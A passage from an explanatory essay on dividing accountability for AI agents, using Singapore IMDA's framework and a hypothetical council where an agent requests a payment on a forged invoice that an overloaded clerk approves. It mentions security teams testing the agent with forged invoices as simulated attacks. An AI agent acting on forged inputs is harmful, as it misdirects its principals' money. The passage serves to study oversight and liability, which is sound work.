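Singapore's framework holds that both the organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable. Because several teams share the work, IMDA gives an example of how to divide the duties. The last column applies it to the council:

| Group | Duties in IMDA's example | In the council |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the escalation process | The finance director decides which payments need approval and who gives it |
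| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | The IT team tests the approval screen and watches the queue |
| Security teams | Set minimum protections and test them with simulated attacks | The security team tries forged invoices on the agent |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training and report problems | The clerk reads requests and reports an unmanageable load |

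This is a plan for managing risk and doesn't decide who is legally liable. It also doesn't explicitly make any group responsible for the reviewers' workload. The accounting firm PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, comes closer to assigning that responsibility. For an agent that drafts reports, specialists review each draft, and a "use case owner" is responsible for ensuring suitable human oversight.

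### A tired clerk approves a wrong payment

On the last day of the month, a clerk approves the agent's request to pay a plumber €940, within the clerk's €1,000 limit. The invoice is forged and lists a fraudster's account number. The screen shows that number beside the plumber's real one, but the clerk misses the difference and the money is lost. This is the clerk's 140th request of the day, although the contract sets a maximum of 50.

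The council should bear the loss first. It still owes the real plumber €940, because paying a stranger does not normally settle a debt. It cannot send the plumber to the clerk or the agent for the money, because an employer is generally responsible for what its staff do in the course of their work, and the agent has no money and is not a legal person.

The council may then recover something from the vendor, depending on why the clerk received 140 requests. If the software ignored the limit, the vendor broke the contract. The vendor will reply that the screen showed the mismatch and that a council employee approved the payment anyway. California reduces a claim for negligence in proportion to the fault of others. If a court applied a similar rule and put 40% of the fault on the council's side, the vendor would owe €564. If the finance director had raised the limit to clear the queue, the vendor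 might owe nothing.

Inside the council, the director should then bear most of the responsibility, because they allowed a workload that made careful review impossible. If monitoring the queue was the IT team's job, they should answer for failing to notice it. The security team should answer for never testing with a forged invoice. The clerk should explain what happened and get some rest, and perhaps retraining, but should not have to repay the money or face discipline.

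To check whether that is fair, we can ask how other clerks would have done. If they catch one in five planted invoices at the end of such a day, four out of five would have approved this payment too, and punishing this clerk would mostly be punishing bad luck. The answer would be different if this had been the clerk's tenth request and the clerk had been watching a film, or if the clerk had used a script to click "approve", and different again if the clerk had known about the forgery.

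The council can only work this out from good records. If a log shows the clerk's name and the time of approval, but not the size of the queue or who raised the limit, the clerk will appear responsible whatever the real cause. Bucci and Lu want records reliable enough that whoever granted the authority for an action cannot credibly deny doing so. The council should therefore log changes to the agent's permissions and the reviewers' workload as carefully as approvals.
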